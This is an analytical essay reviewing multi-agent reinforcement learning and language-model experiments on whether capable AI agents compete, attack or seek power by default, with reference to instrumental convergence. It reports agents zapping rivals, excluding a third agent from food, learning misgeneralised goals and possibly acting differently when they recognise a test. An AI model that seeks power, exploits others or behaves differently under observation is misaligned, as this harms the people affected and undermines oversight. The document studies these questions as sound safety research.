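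Rewarding agents for the group's success doesn't guarantee cooperation in new situations either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a language model on collective reward and tested it on games outside its training. In a public goods game, the model's average contribution rose to 81% of what it had, fell to 31% fifty training steps later, and then recovered to about half. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed close to the maximum, so the rules sustained cooperation.

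The model also became worse at coordinating in the Stag Hunt. Its reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but self-interest no more often than before. This suggests that fear explains the decline in coordination better than greed does, if the model's stated reasons are accurate.

### Current models in Harvest and Cleanup

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in groups of five. They told each agent in the prompt that only its own points counted. In Harvest, they also explained that a patch with no apples left would never regrow, so the models, unlike the apple collectors, didn't have to discover this themselves.

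Every group of identical models stripped the orchard in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 agents made the orchard last much longer than other models did by waiting for apples to regrow. But from the third of the five trials on, almost all of these agents noted that holding back didn't benefit them because other agents took the apples.

The researchers then put Claude Opus 5.5 in a group with four different models. In Harvest, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard disappeared as fast as it did with the less careful models. In Cleanup, it kept cleaning even after noticing that another agent never did, and earned far less than it had among copies of itself. The rules probably explain the difference, since the model and its stated objective were the same in both games. One agent can clean enough for the whole group in Cleanup, but it can't save a patch of apples in Harvest through its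 own restraint alone.

Agents in this version of Harvest can also zap each other, which sends the target away and freezes it for 12 steps. Zapping deducts no points. The main results concern harvesting and cleaning, so they are evidence of over-harvesting rather than attack.

Negotiation may make restraint easier to sustain. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents with private deadlines and budgets had to negotiate for time on one shared machine. Some gave up an immediate advantage to honor an earlier deal, and one explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." It was mainly recent frontier models that honored deals this way, and only when they could remember earlier rounds, so both the models' earlier training and the environment's rules seem to have contributed.

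### Models that write the policy

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Víctor Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write such programs for ten agents in Gathering and Cleanup. Each model revised its program three times. The feedback was sometimes only the average reward, and sometimes also included measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

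With reward alone, one program for Gathering divided the map into strips but also fired at nearby agents and chased those it had already hit once. A program produced with the extra measures assigned each agent the area that agent could reach before the others, and no agent fired.

All ten agents ran the same program, as the prompt stated, so attacking could not give one program an advantage over another. The prompt also asked for the highest reward per agent, which meant maximizing the group's total. The combat code probably came from earlier training and from the prompt, which described a beam for removing "rivals" and supplied a ready-made function called "exploitative_action". The prompt may have encouraged restraint too, since the feedback that preceded the peaceful program defined peace as an absence of aggressive beaming.

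The extra measures hardly changed the harvest in Gathering. Gemini's programs collected 4.59 apples per step with them and 4.58 without, close to the map's maximum of roughly 4.8. In Cleanup, the measures raised Gemini's total from 1.79 to 2.75, partly because they helped it estimate how many agents should clean.

### Changing the rules for selfish models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of four social dilemmas without changing the models. They told six language-model agents to maximize their own points in these games, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. Under the original rules, all the recent models defected almost every time, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

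The researchers then tried four kinds of rules, which they call mechanisms:

- repetition, in which the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round;
- reputation, in which players change partners but see their new partner's record;
- mediation, in which players can let a third party choose for them, following a plan they know in advance;
- contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on what each one does.

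In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If the game is repeated, a player whose partner never forgives a defection can expect 10 points from always cooperating and 7 from always defecting. A contract can remove the dilemma even in a single round. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector keeps 1 and the cooperator gets 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

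In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens when models that score well become more common in the population.

| Rules | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation (also earlier partners' records) | 0.23 | not tested |
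| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The rules caused this cooperation. When the models explained why they cooperated, they mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever fairness or social norms. Selection reduced cooperation when there was no mechanism and increased it under the three mechanisms where this could be tested. But selection only changed how common each model was, while the training in Trust-and-Split led models to find new ways of exploiting each other.

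Results can also be unequal when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies only to these versions of the mechanisms, and that agents may cooperate at the expense of others outside the game.

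## Does restraint in these games count against default competition?

Commentators read the Gathering experiment in opposite ways when it came out in 2017. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* linked it to warnings that AI could threaten human existence. Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* reported that more intelligent networks turned aggressive sooner, but only where aggression benefited them. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, wrote that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment, because machines learn what people teach them, and advised against giving agents guns if you don't want them to shoot.

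Leibo and colleagues gave every agent in Gathering the same weapon, a beam, and no reward for firing it, yet some pairs fired constantly and others rarely. An argument against a default competitive drive starts with the agents that rarely fired.

### The argument from restraint

The argument has three premises:

1. If capable agents had a default competitive drive, agents able to attack others or block their access to resources would usually do so, whatever their rewards and training.
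2. In many experiments, agents had this ability and did not use it.
3. Those experiments are reasonably representative of the goals and training that agents could have.

If all three are true, competition is not the default, and whether agents compete depends on their rewards and training.

The answer depends on what "usually" means. Suppose researchers picked ten set-ups at random and found agents peaceful in five. If agents competed in 90% of all set-ups, the chance of five or more peaceful results would be about 0.2%. If they competed in 60%, it would be about 37%. A handful of peaceful results can therefore be strong evidence against a nearly universal drive, but not against one that appears in slightly more than half of set-ups.

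Nobody has a random sample of this kind, so the table lists some of the main experiments. In all but the last, agents could attack, fine or steal from each other.

| Study | Reward | Partners | Attack available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, Gathering | Selfish | One co-player | Time-out beam | Fired often when apples were scarce, less when they were plentiful |
| Perolat and colleagues, Harvest | Selfish | Eleven co-players | Time-out beam | Stopped firing, then resumed once apples ran short |
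| McKee and colleagues, HarvestPatch | 0° target (roughly selfish) | Drawn from a population of 30 | Fining beam | Learned to stop firing, but over-harvested |
| Garbus and Pollack, trading game | Selfish | Three co-players | Stealing food | Mostly traded, but some agents blocked others |
| Melting Pot, Territory: Rooms | Selfish | Training group, then strangers | Shooting | Scores suggest that one group kept the peace |
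| Hughes and colleagues, Harvest | Penalty for receiving less | Four co-players | Fining beam | Preserved the apples by fining |
| Baker, Oasis | Random shares in training, selfish in tests | Two co-players | Direct attack | Two agents kept the third from the food |
| Weis and colleagues, Prisoner's Dilemma | Selfish | Learners and random fixed strategies | None | Cooperated |

Selfish agents that could attack held back in several of these experiments, so the second premise is true if "many" means more than a few. Whether their restraint supports the conclusion is harder to determine.

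### Capable and patient agents

The claim of default competition is about capable agents, so its defenders can object that restraint among simple agents doesn't count against it. The Gathering results support this objection, because agents fired at each other more often when Leibo and colleagues made them more patient or gave them larger networks.

But these networks were tiny. The standard one had two hidden layers of 32 units each, which gives about 34,000 parameters for the size of the agent's view. Even small language models have hundreds of millions. A trend among networks this small is a weak guide to what highly capable agents would do, and the trend ran the other way in Wolfpack. Patience is better evidence for the objection, since more patient agents defected more in both games.

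Leibo and colleagues also note that scientists use learning methods like theirs to model how animals form habits, and they conclude that the experiments concern cooperation by habit rather than by deliberate choice. An agent that deliberates might spot a profitable attack that trial and error had missed, or it might foresee that its target would hit back.

Language models provide some evidence about agents that reason before they act. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, recent models defected more than the older GPT-4o in one-off dilemmas, which supports the objection better than the Gathering results do. But they mostly cooperated once repetition or contracts gave them an incentive to. Greater capability seems to have made them follow incentives more closely rather than compete regardless of them.

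Greater capability might also reduce some of the cooperation in the table. Weis and colleagues had agents play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, a selfish agent does best by defecting, because its partner can't respond afterward. If both agents expect this, cooperating in round 99 brings neither of them any benefit in round 100, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The researchers considered 100 rounds close enough to an endless game for the small networks they used, but a more capable agent that kept count of the rounds might defect near the end.

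It would not necessarily defect from the start. Baker cites a 1982 result by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, who showed that rational players often cooperate in a game of known length if they are unsure whether the other player is rational or just plays tit-for-tat. A simplified case shows how little doubt is needed. Suppose an agent's partner plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. With the payoffs that Weis and colleagues used, the agent's average totals over 100 rounds are:

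- always defecting: 2 points against tit-for-tat and 0 against a defector, for an average of 2p;
- playing tit-for-tat: 100 points against tit-for-tat and −1 against a defector, for an average of 100p − (1 − p).

Tit-for-tat earns more when p is above 1/99, or about 1%. A capable and entirely selfish agent can therefore have good reason to cooperate for most of the game if there is a small chance that its partner will reciprocate.

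### Peace that needs little restraint

A defender of default competition can also accept most of the peaceful results, because selfish agents had little to gain from firing when apples were plentiful or when their only weapon was a fining beam. In Harvest, the groups studied by Perolat and colleagues and by Hughes and colleagues preserved their apples through time-outs and fines, not by refraining from attack.

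Oasis is an even worse example of peace, because two allies shut out a third agent. Baker also trained agents in fixed teams of two against one. The pair consistently controlled the food and earned more than the agents with random preferences did, so sharing a goal made the two agents better at excluding the third.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as the conditional thesis that capable, goal-directed systems may find it useful under some conditions to acquire resources or avoid interruption. On this reading, the thesis predicts attacks only where an agent has something to gain by attacking, so a peaceful game with plentiful apples can't count against it. But a defender who explains restraint this way can't call competition the default without showing that agents usually do have something to gain by attacking. The paper holds that philosophical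 criticisms of instrumental convergence don't remove the safety concern but change what evidence its supporters must provide.

That evidence would partly concern how useful other agents are. Thorstad describes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an AI agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. In Gathering, attacking a rival has no such drawback, because rivals never do anything helpful. In Cleanup, an agent that removed the only cleaner would soon have no apples. In Garbus and Pollack's game, an agent that cheated its partner lost a valuable trade. Games in which other agents are only obstacles make attacking look more useful than it would be where agents depend on each other.

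The trading game and Territory are therefore the best cases for the argument. In both, an agent could have gained something immediately by stealing or breaking in, but risked losing more later. But some of the traders learned to block others, and the evidence for peace in Territory comes from scores, not from a count of shots. So the second premise holds, but only a few experiments support it in a way that challenges default competition.

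### How researchers choose games and rewards

Du and colleagues describe one of the two main lines of research on multi-agent learning as an attempt to find common ground among agents, promote their welfare or avoid social dilemmas. Researchers with this aim try different rewards and training methods and develop the ones that lead to cooperation. Their successes show that cooperation can arise in many ways, but not how often it would arise if nobody were trying to produce it.

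The choice of games has the opposite bias, which would make selfish agents look more competitive than they are. Researchers mostly pick social dilemmas, because a game in which selfish agents already do well leaves a new method nothing to improve. To use invented numbers, suppose selfish agents would fight or over-harvest in 30% of all possible games, and researchers adopted 90% of those games but only 10% of the others. They would then study 27 games with fighting or over-harvesting for every 7 without, so selfish agents would fight or over-harvest in 79% of the games in the literature, compared with 30% of all games.

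Some of these failures don't involve competition. In Prisoner's Buddy, another of Baker's games, each of five agents either picks a partner or sits out the round. Two agents that pick each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2 points, and the agent it picked gets 1. If all five picked at random, a choice would be returned only one time in four, so picking a partner would usually lose points. Selfish agents formed no teams and ended with a score of 0, so they failed to cooperate without taking anything from each other.

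Nobody knows how large either bias is, so we can't assume they cancel out, and both sides lack a reliable figure for how often agents compete. Neither peace under a carefully designed reward nor fighting in a game chosen because selfish agents do badly in it proves that such behavior is normal.

Leibo and colleagues varied the rules of Gathering systematically, and some of their settings did not meet the definition of a social dilemma. But the share of settings that produced aggression depended on the range the researchers chose. If they had added more settings with plentiful apples, that share would have fallen without any change in the agents.

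Leibo and colleagues raised a related problem. The policy that is easier to learn differs between Gathering and Wolfpack, so anyone applying the results has to decide which game the real situation resembles. Their example is a narrow corridor, where an agent might need coordination either to stand aside for a partner or to block a rival. How hard each is to learn can affect what agents do, even when the payoffs are the same.

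The answer also depends on which kinds of training count as ordinary. Du and colleagues observe that research on purely competitive games has concentrated on two players whose rewards sum to zero. Agents trained this way learn to compete because winning is their only reward. Competition will be common in a sample that includes these agents and rarer in one that doesn't, so neither the third premise nor its opposite has been proven.

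### When the designers change the goal

A more serious objection is that no experiment with an added reward tests instrumental convergence. The theory is a claim about most goals, so it allows for exceptions, and a penalty for getting ahead of others creates one. On this view, the experiments with inequality penalties, preferred splits and shared rewards show only that designers can create such exceptions.

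One reply is that some agents learned to hold back while their reward stayed selfish. Weis and colleagues kept the same selfish reward and changed only the partners. Agents learned to cooperate when they had a varied set of partners and to defect when they didn't. Morri and colleagues trained an agent with their method, froze it, and used it as a "cooperation teacher" for ordinary learners. These learners came to cooperate, though they would otherwise have settled on defection. Their goals did not change, so a change of goal can't explain their cooperation.

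This reply shows that selfish training does not always lead to defection. It is much weaker evidence about attack, which the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't allow. Cooperation also requires someone to supply the right partners. According to Morri and colleagues, an earlier algorithm for cooperating without being exploited mostly protected itself against a standard learner, and brought about cooperation only when several copies of it were in the game.

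Baker's experiments support a different reply. The agents trained with random shares in each other's rewards, then cooperated when tested with purely selfish rewards. The test rewards can't explain that cooperation, though further selfish training might have removed it. The shares in the main experiments were also zero or positive, so they never rewarded an agent for another's loss. Baker later included negative shares as well and reported that agents then learned to track reputations much more reliably. Baker offered this only as an anecdote to guide future work, but if it holds up, varied relationships may matter more than friendly ones.

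A third reply is that added rewards do change the goal, but that this may not matter, because designers choose a real agent's reward rather than drawing it at random. What most possible goals would favor may therefore be weak evidence about the goals that agents end up with, as Thorstad objected to the theorems on power. Tarsney uses random goals to represent ignorance about an agent, not to argue that real goals are random. He suggests that if we knew nothing about an agent, we should think it just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. Once we know how it was trained, we no longer have to assume this.

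This reply is right about the training claim, but it is limited because designers can choose a competitive reward as easily as a cooperative one, and because an agent may not learn the goal its designers intended. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When the researchers put it somewhere with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. In another case, designers rewarded a system for the height of a red block, hoping it would stack the block on a blue one. It learned to stand the red block on end instead.

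Thorstad expects mistakes like these to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied settings, and objects that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. The objection is reasonable, but the apple collectors are very simple systems too, so anyone who dismisses the key collector for this reason should put equally little weight on an apple collector that refrains from firing.

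Tarsney also explains why a tendency to seek power among agents with random goals could matter even if designers choose the rewards. If agents with most possible goals would seek power, and it is hard to give an agent exactly the intended goal, then designers can't be very confident before release that they have removed the tendency. He does not claim that it is that hard. But the restraint seen in these games can't settle the matter, because researchers could watch those agents for millions of steps in a small grid.

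### Toy games and agent properties

Some researchers doubt that experiments of this kind reveal much about advanced agents, whatever the results. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that toy experiments with current language models are not robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Results from simple games are easy to interpret but hard to generalize, while in complex games it is hard to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning. Language models also react to wording unrelated to the incentives, have probably been trained on text about the classic dilemmas, and may behave differently when they recognize a test.

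Tilli is particularly worried that an agent that is bad at pursuing its goals may cooperate by accident, and that researchers may take this as a sign that it is safe. The same problem arose in Gathering, where some agents were probably peaceful because they could not aim. The worries about wording and about recognizing a test don't apply to the apple-collecting agents, which were not trained on text, but their games are even simpler than most tests of language models. These doubts also weaken the case for default competition, because it is no easier to generalize from fighting in a toy game than from peace.

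The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying the properties of agents instead of judging them by whether they cooperate in a particular scenario. Researchers would find out how a property, such as patience, changes what happens when agents interact, and would use many different tasks to measure how much of that property a given agent has. They could then predict how agents would behave together without simulating every situation the agents might meet.

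The proposed list covers five areas: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, behavior towards social norms, and strategic skill. It separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do. For example, an agent may be very good at making threats but rarely make them. The same distinction separates restraint from a lack of skill.

The apple games and repeated dilemmas already provide some evidence on the first kind of work. The table compares four of the listed properties with results from earlier experiments.

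| Property | Effect in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | More patience led to more firing in Gathering, but it makes reciprocity more worthwhile in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Altruism | Agents that cared only about others collected more in total, but a few agents got most of it |
| Caring about being ahead or behind | Penalties for inequality preserved the apples in one Harvest experiment and led to widespread fining in another |
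| Exploitability | Agents that could exploit each other learned to cooperate, but they took advantage of a partner that could not do the same to them |

None of these properties had the same effect everywhere. Researchers could not tell from an agent's patience whether it was likely to attack unless they also knew how scarce resources were and whether its partners could respond. The proposal allows for this by not labelling any property as good or bad in itself, since its value depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent. But researchers still have to study situations as well as agents.

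Tilli suggests using the remaining games to test predictions. In the simplified example of Gathering with a 25-step time-out, attacking was worthwhile for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 but not for one with 0.9. Researchers could calculate the discount factor at which attacking should become worthwhile on a new map, then train agents and see whether their behavior changes there. A correct prediction would be better evidence that they understood the cause of the restraint than another peaceful game.

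*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tests saved versions of the language model OLMo-3 from different points in its training, using six kinds of test based on the classic convergent drives. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1. Answers that score above 0.5 count as showing such a drive, and the overall measure is the share of answers that do. Comparing versions of one model tests what training contributes more directly than comparing unrelated agents in unrelated games. But the scores describe what a model writes, and a model could write about seizing resources without ever doing it, or seize them without writing about it.

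### How the argument bears on each version of the claim

Restraint in some games doesn't count against the possibility claim, that competing is advantageous in some environments, because Gathering with scarce apples is one such environment.

Restraint in these games is weak evidence against the incentive claim, that competing helps agents achieve most goals in most shared environments. Selfish agents in the trading game earned more by trading than they probably would have by stealing, and a selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can earn more by cooperating if its partner reciprocates. These results show that a selfish agent's best policy depends heavily on what other agents can do for it or to it. But nearly all the agents were rewarded for the same few things, such as apples or points, and when Harris and Suo varied the goals, they found conflict.

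The argument is mainly aimed at the training claim, that ordinary training produces agents that compete. It succeeds against the strong version of that claim, that almost any reward and any kind of training will produce competitive agents. Selfish agents stopped firing when apples were plentiful, learned to trade even when they could steal, and cooperated or defected depending on their training partners. At least some of these results can't be explained by a lack of skill or an added concern for others.

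A more modest version of the training claim still holds. When designers train selfish agents together on a scarce resource, with an easy way to remove rivals and no way for the victims to respond, the agents often learn to attack. Whether that amounts to a default depends on how many real agents will train or work under such conditions, which the experiments don't show. Even if competition is not the default, it may not be rare enough to ignore. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.
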